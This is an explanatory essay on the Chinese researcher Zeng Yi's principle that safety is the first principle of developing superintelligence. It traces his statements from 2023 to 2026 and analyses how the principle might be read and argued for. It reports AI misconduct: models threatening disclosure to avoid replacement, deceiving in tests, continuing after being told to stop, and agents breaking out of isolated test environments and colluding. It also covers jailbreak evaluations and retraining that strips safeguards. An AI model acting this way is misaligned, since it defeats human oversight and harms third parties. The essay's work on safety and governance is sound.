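# Zeng Yi's principle that safety is the first principle of AI development

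## Who Zeng Yi is and where the principle was stated

Zeng Yi (曾毅) is a Chinese artificial intelligence researcher who works on brain-inspired AI, which bases its designs on how the brain works, and on the ethics, safety and governance of AI. In January 2026 Zeng told *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee, that safety must be the "first principle" (第一性原理) of developing superintelligence. A first principle here is a starting point from which other decisions follow, and which nobody trades away for something else. Zeng had been warning about catastrophic risks from AI since at least the spring of 2023, in newspapers and once before the United Nations Security Council, but had not used the phrase in those warnings.

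Zeng considers artificial general intelligence (AGI) still a tool, an information-processing system that generalises widely and approaches or reaches human-level intelligence. Zeng uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that surpasses human intelligence in all respects, and adds that it would be close to a living being. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour agree with what humans intend and value. The alignment method Zeng discusses most is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce the answers that human raters prefer.

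The Chinese word 安全 (anquan) means both safety, in the sense that a system does no accidental harm, and security, the protection of a system or a state from attack, so an English translator has to choose one each time. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), an abridged translation of the January interview, uses "safety" where Zeng talks about guardrails and "security issues" a few lines later for privacy leaks and disinformation. The Chinese text uses 安全 in both places.

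### Career and posts

Zeng built a career at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, China's national research academy. The website of Zeng's research group, BrainCog, lists Zeng as director of the institute's Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab and founding director of its International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance. It also lists teaching posts in the School of Future Technology and the School of Humanities at the Academy's university. In May 2019 Zeng led the team that published the Beijing AI Principles, a proposal for how to research, govern and plan for AI over the long term.

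Zeng later joined several advisory bodies. SCAI's *Yi ZENG* (2025), the biography that the Singapore Conference on AI published for its April 2025 meeting, lists the UN's advisory body on AI, UNESCO's ad hoc expert group on AI ethics, a World Health Organization group on AI in health care, and China's national governance committee for next-generation AI. By then Zeng was also founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and founding director of a Beijing laboratory for "Safe AI and Superalignment". Superalignment means aligning systems that are more capable than the people who have to align them, which is the problem behind the 2026 principle.

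Zeng's affiliation changed in 2026. Yenching Academy's *Zeng Yi* (2025), a report on Zeng's November 2025 lecture at the Peking University academy, still gave the Institute of Automation. So did *People's Daily* in January 2026 and China Daily on 13 February. The news site Guancha's *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026), which covered a panel at the World Peace Forum in Beijing on 4 July, introduced Zeng as Wu Yuzhang Chair Professor at the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence of Renmin University, and still as dean of the Beijing institute. A China News Service report later that month gave the same Renmin title. The move therefore probably happened between mid-February and early July 2026, though China Daily may have carried over the title from January. None of these reports says when the Renmin post began or whether Zeng gave up the post at the Institute of Automation.

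### The statements of 2023

In late March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in the development of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Zeng was one of more than a thousand people who signed it. In May he explained his reasons in an interview with the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Daily*, titled *对话曾毅* ("A conversation with Zeng Yi") (Shen, 2023).

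Zeng's argument for a pause was mostly about speed. Zeng said large generative models could turn a potential risk into an actual one within weeks. Companies were all building these models, but few explained how they would guard against the dangers, and society had begun trying the technology too early and too aggressively. A pause would give people time to think and to fix some of the problems first. Zeng thought the proposed six months were worth trying and better than no preparation at all, but too short to think the risks through and prevent them. Zeng considered the threat from AI as important as climate change, and thought it might be more urgent.

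In that interview, Zeng told Shen that each time AI technology takes a step forward, human thinking about ethics and safety has to take a step forward too. This requires safety to keep pace with capability, which a developer could achieve by moving quickly on both. It does not put safety first, as his later principle would.

Zeng's alarm was not widely shared even among the Chinese experts in the same issue of the paper. Liang Zheng, a vice-dean at Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance, told Shen that new technology always brings risk, that humanity had coped with such risk many times, and that regulators were responding to generative AI in good time.

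In the *Wenhui* coverage, Zeng also described the models of the day as information processing that only looks intelligent. If a user types that they are unhappy and the chatbot asks how it might cheer them up, the user feels understood, but on Zeng's account the program has only linked one piece of text to another. It has no concept of "I", so it cannot tell itself from others, take another's point of view or feel empathy, and therefore cannot really understand emotion. This view echoes the brain-inspired research programme, which treats a sense of self as a precondition for understanding other people. Zeng concluded that such a system may assist human decision-making but cannot replace it, because the system cannot bear responsibility.

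A few weeks later Zeng responded to the complaint that pause letters would hold the technology back. In *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI*, an essay that the newspaper *Global Times* ran on 4 June under a different title, Zeng (2023) argued that the purpose of controlling risk is "to ensure steady and healthy development of AI", and that nobody means to hinder it. Zeng used this argument to defend both the pause letter and the "Statement on AI Risk" of May 2023, a one-sentence declaration that ranked the danger of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

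The essay describes two ways AI might threaten human survival. In the long term, AGI or superintelligence might so far exceed human intelligence that it sees people as people see ants, and it might compete with them for resources. In the short term, the danger comes from stupid systems that do not know what humans are, or what life and death are. Such systems can make mistakes that no human would predict and that neither the machine nor its operators may detect in time. They might also exploit human weaknesses such as hostility and prejudice, or be used by people who mean harm. In June 2023, Zeng thought the short-term danger was much more pressing. The essay says humanity might be able to deal with the long-term danger if research on it started immediately.

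Zeng asked developers to solve as many potential safety risks as they could, called for "extreme and stress testing", and proposed a global AI safety committee that would include every country. The essay requires developers to ensure that AI poses no existential risk, then softens this to making the risk as small as possible. It does not discuss what to do when a safety measure makes a model less capable, a question on which the 2026 principle takes a side.

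### The Security Council briefing

On 18 July 2023 the Security Council held its first debate on AI, under the presidency of the United Kingdom. Two outside experts briefed it after the Secretary-General spoke. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, spent much of his briefing on testing and argued that governments cannot hold companies to account without reliable ways to measure what their systems do. Zeng spoke next and presented his briefing as a "personal view". China's ambassador spoke for the government later in the meeting.

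In the verbatim record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), Zeng starts with the good that AI could do. Zeng said that most work on AI for the UN's development goals went into education and health care, and very little into biodiversity, climate or peace. AI could help countries spot disinformation and misunderstandings between them, Zeng added, and defend networks rather than attack them.

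Zeng based the warnings on a view also expressed in the *Wenhui* interview, that today's AI, including generative AI, has "no real understanding", so nobody should trust it as a responsible agent. Zeng concluded that AI should not make life-and-death decisions directly. It should not automate diplomacy, least of all negotiations between countries, because it might amplify human deception and distrust. It should never pretend to be human, and Zeng objected even to chatbots that write "I think", because there is no "I" in the model. Humans must control all AI-enabled weapon systems. Zeng said nominal control would not count, because an operator given more information than a person can take in is not really in control. Humans must also keep the final decision on the use of nuclear weapons.

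In the claim that drew most on the June essay, Zeng then told the Council that both near-term and long-term AI "carry a risk of causing human extinction". The near-term risk exists because people have found no protection against an AI that exploits their weaknesses. In the long term, humans have not given superintelligence "any practical reasons why it should protect humankind", and a solution might take decades. As a preliminary direction, Zeng's group suggested that humans may have to change how they treat one another, other species and the environment. The record does not include the group's reasoning, but presumably they thought a superintelligence would have little reason to treat a weaker species better than humans do.

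Zeng asked the Council to consider a working group on AI for peace and security that would cover near-term and long-term problems. He reasoned that experts would agree on scientific questions more easily than diplomats would. He also said the UN should have the central role in building a wider framework.

The phrase "first principle" is not in the briefing or in *AI for the good of international peace and security* (Zeng, 2023), the text Zeng published the next day, which differs from the record in small ways. Zeng told the Council that superintelligence was dangerous and that humans must keep control of weapons, but did not say how a developer should weigh safety against capability. The briefing is good evidence that Zeng held some of the premises of the later principle by 2023, but no evidence that Zeng had already stated it.

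### The People's Daily interview and after

*为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"; Peng and Zeng, 2026) is a dialogue between Zeng and Peng Fei, a *People's Daily* commentator, published on page 7 of the newspaper on 9 January 2026. Peng asks why superintelligence causes so much more worry than AGI; why it should not follow the pattern of earlier technologies, whose harms people eventually brought under control; what approach governance should take; and whether global cooperation is possible when countries and companies are racing each other. Zeng states the principle at the start of his answer to the third question, as the basic rule from which the rest of the approach follows.

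In the interview, Zeng says that safety must be the first principle of "developing superintelligence" (发展超级人工智能), and a little earlier describes AGI as a tool with broad uses. The wider version, that safety should be the first principle of AI development in general (安全应是人工智能发展的第一性原理), goes further than the interview does. A web search for that wording turns up no earlier use by Zeng, but this is weak evidence, because Zeng gives many lectures and the search would miss a lecture or post with slightly different words. January 2026 is best taken as the earliest known date for the phrase, and superintelligence as its documented scope. English readers may have missed the phrase because China Daily's February translation has "first priority" instead.

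Peng opens the conversation with an October 2025 statement that called for a halt to superintelligence development and was signed by scientists and well-known people in politics and business. Zeng explains what worries people about superintelligence and clearly shares the worry. He does not mention signing the statement, so the interview does not establish that he did, though his signature would not be surprising after the 2023 letter.

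Publication in *People's Daily* shows that the Party's newspaper was willing to present this view to its readers, but it does not make the view policy. One of the paper's own commentators asked the questions, and Zeng appears there as a researcher and as dean of the Beijing institute. *China Daily* attached a notice that the views were not necessarily its own.

Zeng has since spoken about safety with other emphases. Guancha reported that at the World Peace Forum in July 2026, Zeng repeated the extinction warning from the Security Council almost word for word and added that nobody will ever build a mathematically safe AI. Later that month, at a forum of the China Association for Science and Technology, Zeng described the research team's catalogue of 176 patterns of negative human behaviour. According to Zhao, Liu and Kong (2026), in *人工智能安全风险凸显 业内专家共议“让AI做成好事”*, current large models displayed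 fewer than 30 of them, which Zeng took to mean that many risks had yet to surface.

Zeng's most recent statement sounds the most relaxed. In November 2026, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, where Zeng chairs the conference's AI committee, Guangming Online asked how safety and development are related. Xing (2026), in *乌镇声音｜曾毅* ("Voices from Wuzhen: Zeng Yi"), reports that Zeng rejected the idea of a balance between the two and said that they should advance together. The philosopher Mencius wrote that a person who cannot have both fish and bear's paw must choose. Zeng said that with AI safety one can have both, because research had shown that a model can become highly safe with no real loss in its ability to solve problems. Zeng does not use the words "first principle" in this interview, and little in it suggests that in January Zeng had told developers to keep the guardrails up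 even if the model's abilities might suffer.

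## What it means to call safety a first principle

In the January interview, Zeng said that treating safety as a first principle means making it the model's "gene" (基因), which cannot be deleted (不可删除) or violated (无法违背). It also means that developers must not lower the guardrails just because these might affect the model's abilities. A guardrail is any measure in or around a model that stops harmful behaviour.

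### The wording and its translation

An organism carries its genes from conception, and they shape how it grows. Comparing safety to genes therefore places it inside the model from the start of development, unlike a filter that a company adds before release. The comparison does not imply that safety is permanent, because genes mutate and biologists can edit them. Presumably this is why Zeng added that safety cannot be deleted or violated.

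The two Chinese negatives differ in strength. 不可 can mean "must not" or "cannot", so 不可删除 could be an order to developers or a description of the model. 无法 means there is no way to do something, so 无法违背 literally describes a model unable to break the rule. Zeng does not say whom these words apply to. A developer, a customer or a thief might delete a safeguard, and so might the model, if it can change itself.

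The words about guardrails are the most practical part, and they exclude only one reason for lowering them. Zeng does not forbid a developer from removing a filter because it blocks the wrong things. He also does not say how high the guardrails have to be, so a company with weak guardrails could obey this part of the sentence by leaving them alone. It would still fall short of the next sentence, in which Zeng asks developers to consider hazards as fully as possible, strengthen the model against them, and defend actively instead of reacting.

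China Daily's English translation makes the principle milder, partly by replacing "first principle" with "first priority". The version it put on its website on 12 February 2026 keeps the "genes" but leaves out active defence and the statement that safety cannot be deleted or violated. On the website, the guardrails should not come down "over concerns" about capability. The 13 February edition changes this to "simply over concerns", although the Chinese has no word for "simply". That word could let a developer argue that the loss of capability was a proven fact rather than a concern, or that there was a second reason as well. China Daily calls its text excerpts, so the omissions may only have saved space, but "first priority" was the translator's choice.

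### A starting point is different from a top priority

Safety as a first principle applies while the developer is still deciding what to build, whereas safety as a top priority gets money and time before other things the developer already wants. Physicists use the same Chinese term, 第一性原理, for calculations that start from basic laws instead of fitted data.

A developer might plan to train a model on everything on the web, including papers on dangerous viruses. If safety is the first item on a list of priorities, the developer trains the model and then spends money first on finding and blocking dangerous answers. If safety is the starting point, the developer asks before training which papers the model should read at all, whether it should ever act without a person's approval, and whether anyone outside the company should get a copy. A developer who starts with training may eventually ask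 the same questions, but only after making the expensive decisions.

Fan Yaolin (2026), a researcher at a cyberspace security centre under China's industry ministry, makes a similar argument in *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能* ("What kind of AGI do we need"). Fan argues that safety should grow in a system like a load-bearing structure, and that a check before deployment or a patch afterwards is no substitute. Fan reasons that a defender has to cover every route around an external guardrail, while an attacker needs to find only one that the defender missed. Fan writes about AGI, not superintelligence, but the comparison explains Zeng's "gene" well because an architect cannot add load-bearing walls at the end.

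A developer who treats safety as a first principle still has to choose between designs that differ in both safety and capability, and the principle alone does not determine which to choose.

### Three readings of the principle

Suppose a developer can build one of three models. The models and all the numbers are an illustration and do not come from Zeng.

| Model | Capability | Risk of serious harm | Capability minus twice the risk |
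|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 4% | 82 |
| B | 80 | 1% | 78 |
| C | 10 | 0.9% | 8.2 |

The developer could subtract a penalty for risk from capability. If the penalty is two points of capability for each percentage point of risk, as in the last column, the developer builds A. With a penalty above 3⅓ points, B scores higher than A, and above 80 points even B scores less than zero, so the developer does better to build nothing. But whatever the penalty, a large enough gain in capability will outweigh any increase in risk.

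Under a threshold rule, the developer discards every model above a set level of risk and builds the most capable of those that remain. With the limit at 2%, the developer rules out A, however capable it is, and builds B, which is easily the more capable of the remaining two. The rule's weakness is that somebody has to choose the limit, and a small difference in risk can decide whether a model passes, as when one at 1.9% passes and one at 2.1% fails. With a limit of 0.5%, the developer could build none of the three.

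Under a strict priority rule, the developer always chooses the safest option and uses capability only to break ties. The developer therefore builds C, giving up 70 points of capability to reduce risk by a tenth of a percentage point, which is probably less than the error in any real estimate. If building nothing carries no risk, the rule requires the developer to build nothing.

Zeng's wording rules out the scoring rule. Suppose A is B with its guardrails lowered, so the developer gains ten points of capability and accepts three more percentage points of risk. Zeng forbids this trade, but A scores higher than B if the rule deducts two points for each percentage point of risk.

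Strict priority suits the words "must" and "first", but it fits badly with the rest of what Zeng says. At the end of the interview he asks for a slightly slower pace (稍稍放慢节奏), whereas strict priority would require a full stop. Xing reports that in November 2026 Zeng said all the work on safety rules was meant to promote steady development. He wanted governments to find hazards for companies and help fix them as a public service, which would make little sense if companies ought to build nothing. He was talking about AI in general there, however, and may be stricter about superintelligence. The January interview is compatible with the view that nobody should build a superintelligence for now.

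The strict rule also assumes that building nothing is safe. The scientist and educator Gong Ke rejects this in an interview with the magazine Caixin, *对话龚克* ("A conversation with Gong Ke"; Xu, 2026). Gong argues that people cannot demand absolute safety and stand still, and that failing to develop is the greatest danger. If so, building nothing is also risky, and the strict rule may no longer recommend it. The objection is much weaker against a threshold rule, because a developer who accepts a 2% risk is not demanding absolute safety.

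The threshold rule comes closest to Zeng's position. In the November 2025 lecture, according to Yenching Academy, he asked for people to use AI reliably "within prescribed boundaries", with more caution where the risks are high. In February 2026, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues), on which Zeng is a corresponding author, presented a set of safety tests "guided by the 'first principle' of AI safety". It distinguishes baselines that every AI system must meet from "red-lines" for newer and more serious risks. Both are thresholds, although the main results rank 18 models against one another rather than passing or failing them. The models are ordinary language models, so a month after the interview Zeng's group was already using the phrase for more than superintelligence.

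A plain threshold is still too permissive for Zeng. Suppose the developer lowers B's guardrails a little to get a model with capability 85 and a risk of 1.8%. Under the threshold rule, the developer should choose this model because it is more capable than B and within the 2% limit, even though the developer lowered guardrails for the sake of capability. Zeng's principle is best read as a threshold combined with a ban on such trades. A system above the limit is unacceptable however capable it is, and developers below the limit still may not give up existing protection for more capability. Zeng has not said where the limit should be, or who would measure the risk of a superintelligence that does not exist yet.

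### What "cannot be violated" can require

Zeng seemed to take back part of this when he said at the World Peace Forum in July 2026 that nobody will ever build a mathematically safe AI. Guancha's Chinese report has "possibly safe" (可能安全), which makes little sense and is probably a mistake for "provably safe". If so, he meant that nobody will ever be able to prove that an AI does no harm.

In that case "cannot be violated" might mean that developers make some violations impossible, since it cannot be a promise that the model will never break the rule. A model with no connection to a bank, for example, cannot transfer money. But this protection works only if the isolation holds. That same month, Zhao, Liu and Kong reported OpenAI's admission that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing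 AI models. A superintelligence would presumably be even better at finding gaps in the isolation.

A more defensible meaning is that safety is inviolable in the sense that a right can be. Governments often violate rights, but calling a right inviolable means that no violation is acceptable and that nobody may authorise one in return for some other benefit. For AI, this would mean that the limit on risk has no exceptions, and that a developer whose model breaks a safety rule has to repair or withdraw the model. A model that meets the limit could still do harm, since a low risk is not zero.

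This is weaker than the literal Chinese, but it agrees with the conclusion Zeng drew at the forum. He said that because AI will never be fully safe, people should never use it to make their decisions for them. He also said that humans are responsible for controlling every AI system, and warned that they will lose control once they want to give up that responsibility. Human control would then have to provide the part of the guarantee that the model can't.

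### Can safety be undeletable if anyone can retrain the model?

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it behaves. Some companies publish them. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) reports that by August 2026 anyone could download Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters that was then the largest open-source model in the world.

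Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, and this can undo its safety training. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) notes in a survey of earlier work that this can happen even when the person retraining the model means no harm. Many companies also run guard models, separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs. These help a company that runs the model on its own computers, but they cannot stop someone from changing a downloaded copy.

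Researchers are trying to build models that resist such tampering. The method most like Zeng's "gene" is to filter the training data, so that the model never learns how to do certain dangerous things. This leaves no safeguard to delete, but somebody can still teach the model what it missed. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tests both this method and circuit-breaking, which trains a model so that its internal processing breaks down when it starts to produce something harmful. The paper concludes that both are "useful – but not unbreakable". Work on preemptive unlearning is more ambitious. It aims to prepare a model before release so that later training cannot give it a chosen ability, while the model otherwise works normally.

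It is hard to tell how well such defences work because researchers have tested them with different attacks and measured success in different ways. *TamperBench* (2026) attempts to provide a common test, with nine kinds of tampering and 21 open-weight models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper, treats safeguards inside the model as essential for open releases but describes them as "early-stage and technically demanding".

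Developers can make safety harder to remove, but they do not yet know how to make removal impossible for someone with the weights and enough computing power and time. Filtering training data also suits Zeng's purpose badly, because it protects people by keeping the model ignorant, and a superintelligence could probably work out what was left out. Zeng wants a superintelligence to have a positive disposition, such as concern for others. In a system like today's models, that disposition would be stored in the weights, where further training could change it.

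Taken literally, the principle would forbid anyone to publish the weights of a superintelligence. Zeng does not say this in the interview, where open weights never come up. Under the less drastic threshold rule, the harm that retrained copies might do would count as part of a model's risk. In the example, B might carry a risk of 1% on the company's own computers and 5% once anyone can download it. With a limit of 2%, the company could offer B as a service but could not publish its weights.

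Safety that nobody can delete also has a drawback, because developers make mistakes about what is safe and cannot correct a safeguard they are unable to remove. It would be better if only the people responsible for the model could edit the "gene", and only to repair it.

### Attack, defence and evaluation

For risks that people already understand, such as privacy leaks and disinformation, Zeng relies on a cycle of attack, defence and evaluation (攻击—防御—评估). Testers attack a model, for instance by trying to make it reveal personal data. Developers strengthen it against the attacks that worked. Evaluators check whether the new version resists them, and the testers start again. *PandaGuard* (2025) is a framework for this work with 19 attack techniques and 12 defences, and its evaluation covers 49 models.

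Tong and colleagues carried out the attack and evaluation steps on 22 models, with tests for 94 kinds of risk. They tested each model with and without five jailbreaking methods, which trick a model into dropping its refusals. On basic content safety, Meta's Llama models looked robust when the testers asked for harmful material directly, but under attack their failure rate rose several-fold, and in some cases by orders of magnitude. Anthropic's Claude models remained robust under attack and sometimes failed less often than without it. A developer who had evaluated the Llama models without attacking them would have greatly overestimated their safety.

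Nearly all the models did well on basic safety and industry-specific risks. They did much worse in newer areas, such as autonomous agents, scientific research and robots. Tong and colleagues suspect that this is because researchers defined the basic risks first, and developers have since worked the known patterns into their training data and filters. If they are right, the cycle handles familiar risks, as Zeng says, but only after someone has thought to look for them. Zeng said in July 2026, as reported by Zhao, Liu and Kong, that scattered defences against single problems cannot cover every risk.

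The cycle also fits awkwardly with the "gene" metaphor, because repeatedly repairing a finished model looks a lot like the patching that Fan rejects. The cycle builds safety in only if its rounds take place before release and developers use what they learn to train the next model. If a round failed with a superintelligence, people might not survive to run another.

### A morality of the system's own

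Zeng expects RLHF to fail for superintelligence. Because a superintelligence may be self-aware, he says, the safer ideal is for it to develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself. He wants AI to go from conforming to ethics (合乎伦理) to having morals (拥有道德).

*Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work. Zeng had already held that today's models have no self and therefore no real understanding, and the paper applies this view to good and evil. It draws on Descartes, arguing that "I think, therefore I am" is sound but "you think, therefore you are" is not.

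Zeng and colleagues would therefore start by giving the system a sense of self. It learns to perceive its own body, gathers experience, and learns how its actions affect others. It can then develop theory of mind (the ability to work out what others think and want) and affective empathy (the ability to share what they feel). Moral intuition is supposed to grow out of these, followed by moral reasoning and altruistic behaviour. The idea comes from mammals, whose care for their offspring gradually widened to mates, kin and groups. Zeng and colleagues want developers to start early, while people can still control AI, and to treat it rather like a child. A system that later became much stronger could draw on its own experience when dealing with weaker beings.

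The experiments behind this are small. *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, an undated set of slides by Zeng, lists a model that reproduces the rubber hand illusion, in which a person starts to feel that an artificial hand is their own. It also lists work on recognising oneself in a mirror and a "very initial" form of altruistic behaviour. These results are a long way from superintelligence, and they cannot show that empathy would last as a system became more powerful. Mammals are only a partly reassuring model, since many that care for their own group attack outsiders. Zeng and colleagues also warn that a system with a good theory of mind can use it to deceive people and escape oversight.

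For this reason, Zeng and colleagues do not rely on inner morality alone. Humans supply "inviolable red lines", corrections and the final decision, and the system's own morality helps it understand what the red lines are for. Inner morality and external rules are consistent here, just as most people would not commit murder even if it were legal, and the law forbids it anyway. When values conflict and the system's own sense of justice does not match what humans want, they let the human guidance decide.

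A problem arises when the system becomes a superintelligence, because Zeng and colleagues see "no reasonable logic" by which it would keep conventional human values. They expect it to ask for rights of its own and to improve on a value system centred on humans. Humans would have to change their values too, until both sides had worked out values for a shared society. They call this "co-alignment". Zeng and colleagues also want AI systems to be able to redraw their own safety boundaries as human values change, but a system that may redraw a boundary is not bound by it in the way that "cannot be violated" suggests.

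Zeng and colleagues could fix a small core of rules and leave the rest open to revision. The obvious core would be human safety, their own example of what the red lines protect. But they do not exempt it from revision, and they describe their list of principles as a first design for later generations of humans and AIs to develop. Someone would also have to enforce a fixed core, and Zeng wants a superintelligence to be moral partly because people may be unable to enforce anything on it. The red line would then hold only as long as the superintelligence agreed with it. Its own morality could give it good reasons to keep the rule, but if it really judged for itself, it could also conclude that the rule is wrong. Zeng and colleagues admit there is "no guarantee" that it would live in harmony with people, though they think it would have good reasons to do so if the two sides agreed on their values.

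## The argument, premise by premise

Zeng never sets out the case for his principle as a formal argument. His reasons in the January interview, together with a claim about capability that he made in Wuzhen in November 2026, amount to five premises:

1. Superintelligence is unlike any earlier tool, so people cannot deploy it first and regulate it later.
2. Small errors in its goals could grow into an irreversible catastrophe.
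3. Present alignment methods will not prevent this.
4. Safety need not cost capability.
5. Making superintelligence safe for everyone requires global cooperation.

### Superintelligence is unlike any earlier tool

People usually regulate a technology after they have started to use it. Cars were on the road for decades before most drivers had seat belts. The deaths in those years were terrible, but the people who remained could still fix the problem. Zeng argues, in China Daily's translation, that superintelligence is different because it may have cognition of its own. People would not understand many of its thoughts and actions, and so would have less control over it.

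OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said something similar about existing models. According to Guancha's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026), he wrote in a September 2026 essay that developers grow modern AI more than they design it. A programmer can trace an ordinary program's behaviour to a rule somebody wrote, but nobody can do this for a large model.

An optimist can reply that superintelligence may arrive gradually, with time to correct each mistake before the next model. Yang Qingfeng (2025), in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析*, examines the "continuity theory" of AI, which treats narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence as stages in the continuous improvement of tools. Yang disagrees and compares the development of AI to a rock that has cracked but not yet split. One of the cracks is the change from a tool to an agent that acts by itself.

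Zeng's argument depends less on whether progress is smooth than on whether people can repair the damage. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report that Zeng co-led, describes an agent on an online coding platform that deleted a company's live database in July 2025 after the user had asked it to pause changes. The platform then separated test databases from live ones. The old pattern of repairing damage afterwards worked even with an agent, because somebody noticed the harm, it was limited, and the platform could prevent a repeat.

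The same report recommends responding quickly to local harms, but requiring evaluation and safeguards before deployment where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also warns that systems able to improve themselves may quickly exceed the level their developers expected, even if nobody set out to build a superintelligence. Development that began gradually could then speed up.

The premise therefore holds in a narrower form than Zeng gives it, namely that people cannot rely on correcting mistakes later when the first serious failure might be irreversible. That claim does not depend on whether a superintelligence would be conscious or close to a living being. The World Internet Conference's own definition of superintelligence mentions only performance.

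### Small errors could become irreversible

Zeng next claims that even small differences between a superintelligence's goals and human values could be catastrophic, because the system's abilities would amplify them. Suppose a hospital tells an AI to shorten its waiting list, and the AI deletes patients from it. If the AI is a scheduling assistant, a clerk notices and puts the patients back. If it runs the whole health service and hides what it does too well for any clerk to notice, the same small error in its goal could kill many people before anyone finds out.

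Bengio, Hinton and colleagues warned in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, 2024) that gains in capability and autonomy may soon "massively amplify AI's impact", and that the risks include an irreversible loss of human control.

Zeng also offers an explanation for the errors. Zhao, Liu and Kong report that at the July 2026 forum he called AI a mirror of human society and said that a model's behaviour reflects the statistics of internet text, not values the model formed by itself. Ding Xiao (2026), in *人工智能学会“使坏”，我们怎么办？* ("AI has learned to misbehave: what should we do?"), adds a second source, the way developers reward models. An answer of "I don't know" often scores worse than a fluent, confident invention, so training can teach a model to invent answers.

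Ding, a computer scientist at the Harbin Institute of Technology, also describes a study in *Nature* on "emergent misalignment", which found that a model taught to behave badly in one task may also behave badly in seemingly unrelated ones. This is probably the best experimental support for Zeng's premise, because it shows that a fault in training can spread well beyond the task where it started. The study does not show that the harm grows with the model's abilities.

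By Zeng's count, current models show fewer than 30 of the 176 catalogued types of bad behaviour. This count is much harder to use, because Zhao, Liu and Kong do not report which models the team tested, how it provoked the behaviour or what counted as a type, and a search turns up no paper with the catalogue.

The gap doesn't necessarily mean that many risks are still hidden, as Zeng thinks it does. The team would get the same result if safety training had removed the other behaviours, if the models had never learned them, or if the testers had not looked hard enough. The count also doesn't measure severity, and one type of behaviour, such as deceiving the people in charge, could matter more than a hundred types of rudeness. The figures are weak evidence for any conclusion until the team publishes its method.

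A sceptic could object that small errors usually have small effects, and that a more intelligent system should be better at working out what people meant. The second point is true but does not help much, because a superintelligence could understand human wishes perfectly and not act on them. Ding's confident model, for example, may have enough information to infer that its user wants the truth, but training has still rewarded it for something else.

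The sceptic has a stronger case on probability. Even the World Internet Conference calls the likelihood and triggering conditions of catastrophic risks uncertain, and says the evidence comes mainly from capability tests and expert opinion. He Tao (2026), in *盖茨、奥尔特曼、马斯克，为何都在担忧这件事*, a commentary for the business news outlet Yicai, reports, for example, that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years above 10%. Nobody can check such a number against past cases. But Zeng needs only the weaker claim that a catastrophe is a serious possibility, because people could not learn from their own extinction.

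### Present methods will not be enough

Zeng doubts RLHF, which depends on human raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a superintelligence designed a reactor that no engineer understood, the raters could reward only what looked right to them. Zeng also said in January that models already deceive people when they face replacement and hide misconduct during tests.

The remark about replacement probably refers to tests that Anthropic published in June 2025 as *Agentic Misalignment*, which the World Internet Conference also cites. The researchers placed models from several developers in fictional businesses, where some threatened to disclose sensitive information to prevent their own replacement or shutdown. A threat is not quite the same as deception, so Zeng may also have had other experiments in mind.

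Later tests by Zeng's group come closer to what he described. Tong and colleagues found that models deceived and feinted in strategic games without anyone asking them to. In tasks where the models acted as agents, some kept pursuing their goal after a human told them to stop.

The UK's AI Security Institute then saw deception aimed at a real person. Xinhua's *部分美国AI模型在测试中被发现持续实施有害行为* (2026) reports that the institute gave agents built on seven models a cybersecurity challenge and ran it 122 times. In ten runs, the agents took 19 actions that clearly went beyond the task. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and those built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who noticed and refused the code.

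There are good reasons to interpret this cautiously. The institute had deliberately opened internet access and switched off some of the companies' safeguards to measure the most the models could do. It found no real harm and no clear sign of similar behaviour outside the tests. Anthropic replied that the set-up did not represent any model it offers, and OpenAI said that the conditions did not reflect ordinary use.

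That defence works less well for the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents. He Tao reports that the agents took control of some of Hugging Face's production servers and read sensitive internal information. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

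Other companies have had similar incidents. According to He Tao, Google admitted that its Gemini model broke into the systems of three real companies during a test in May. But the causes differ. The World Internet Conference notes that OpenAI's model got around the controls, while Anthropic misconfigured its test environments, which gave its models access to outside systems. Anthropic's incidents are therefore mostly evidence of human carelessness.

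None of this proves that RLHF will fail for superintelligence. The Hugging Face break-in is better evidence about containment than about training, and a more secure test environment might have stopped it. But the developers' own assessment supports Zeng. According to Guancha, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory has solved how to monitor and align such advanced systems. Developers have relied partly on reading a model's written reasoning, and Pachocki thinks this is getting harder as that reasoning mixes with outside tools, conversations with people and the work of thousands of other agents.

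Researchers may still find a method that works. Zeng's premise concerns the methods available now, and on those the evidence is on his side.

### Safety need not cost capability

At Wuzhen, Zeng claimed, based on research, that making a model very safe causes no real loss of problem-solving ability. He added that a very safe model can even solve more problems. Xing mentions the work of Zeng's team but names no study. The team tested a similar claim in two of its papers.

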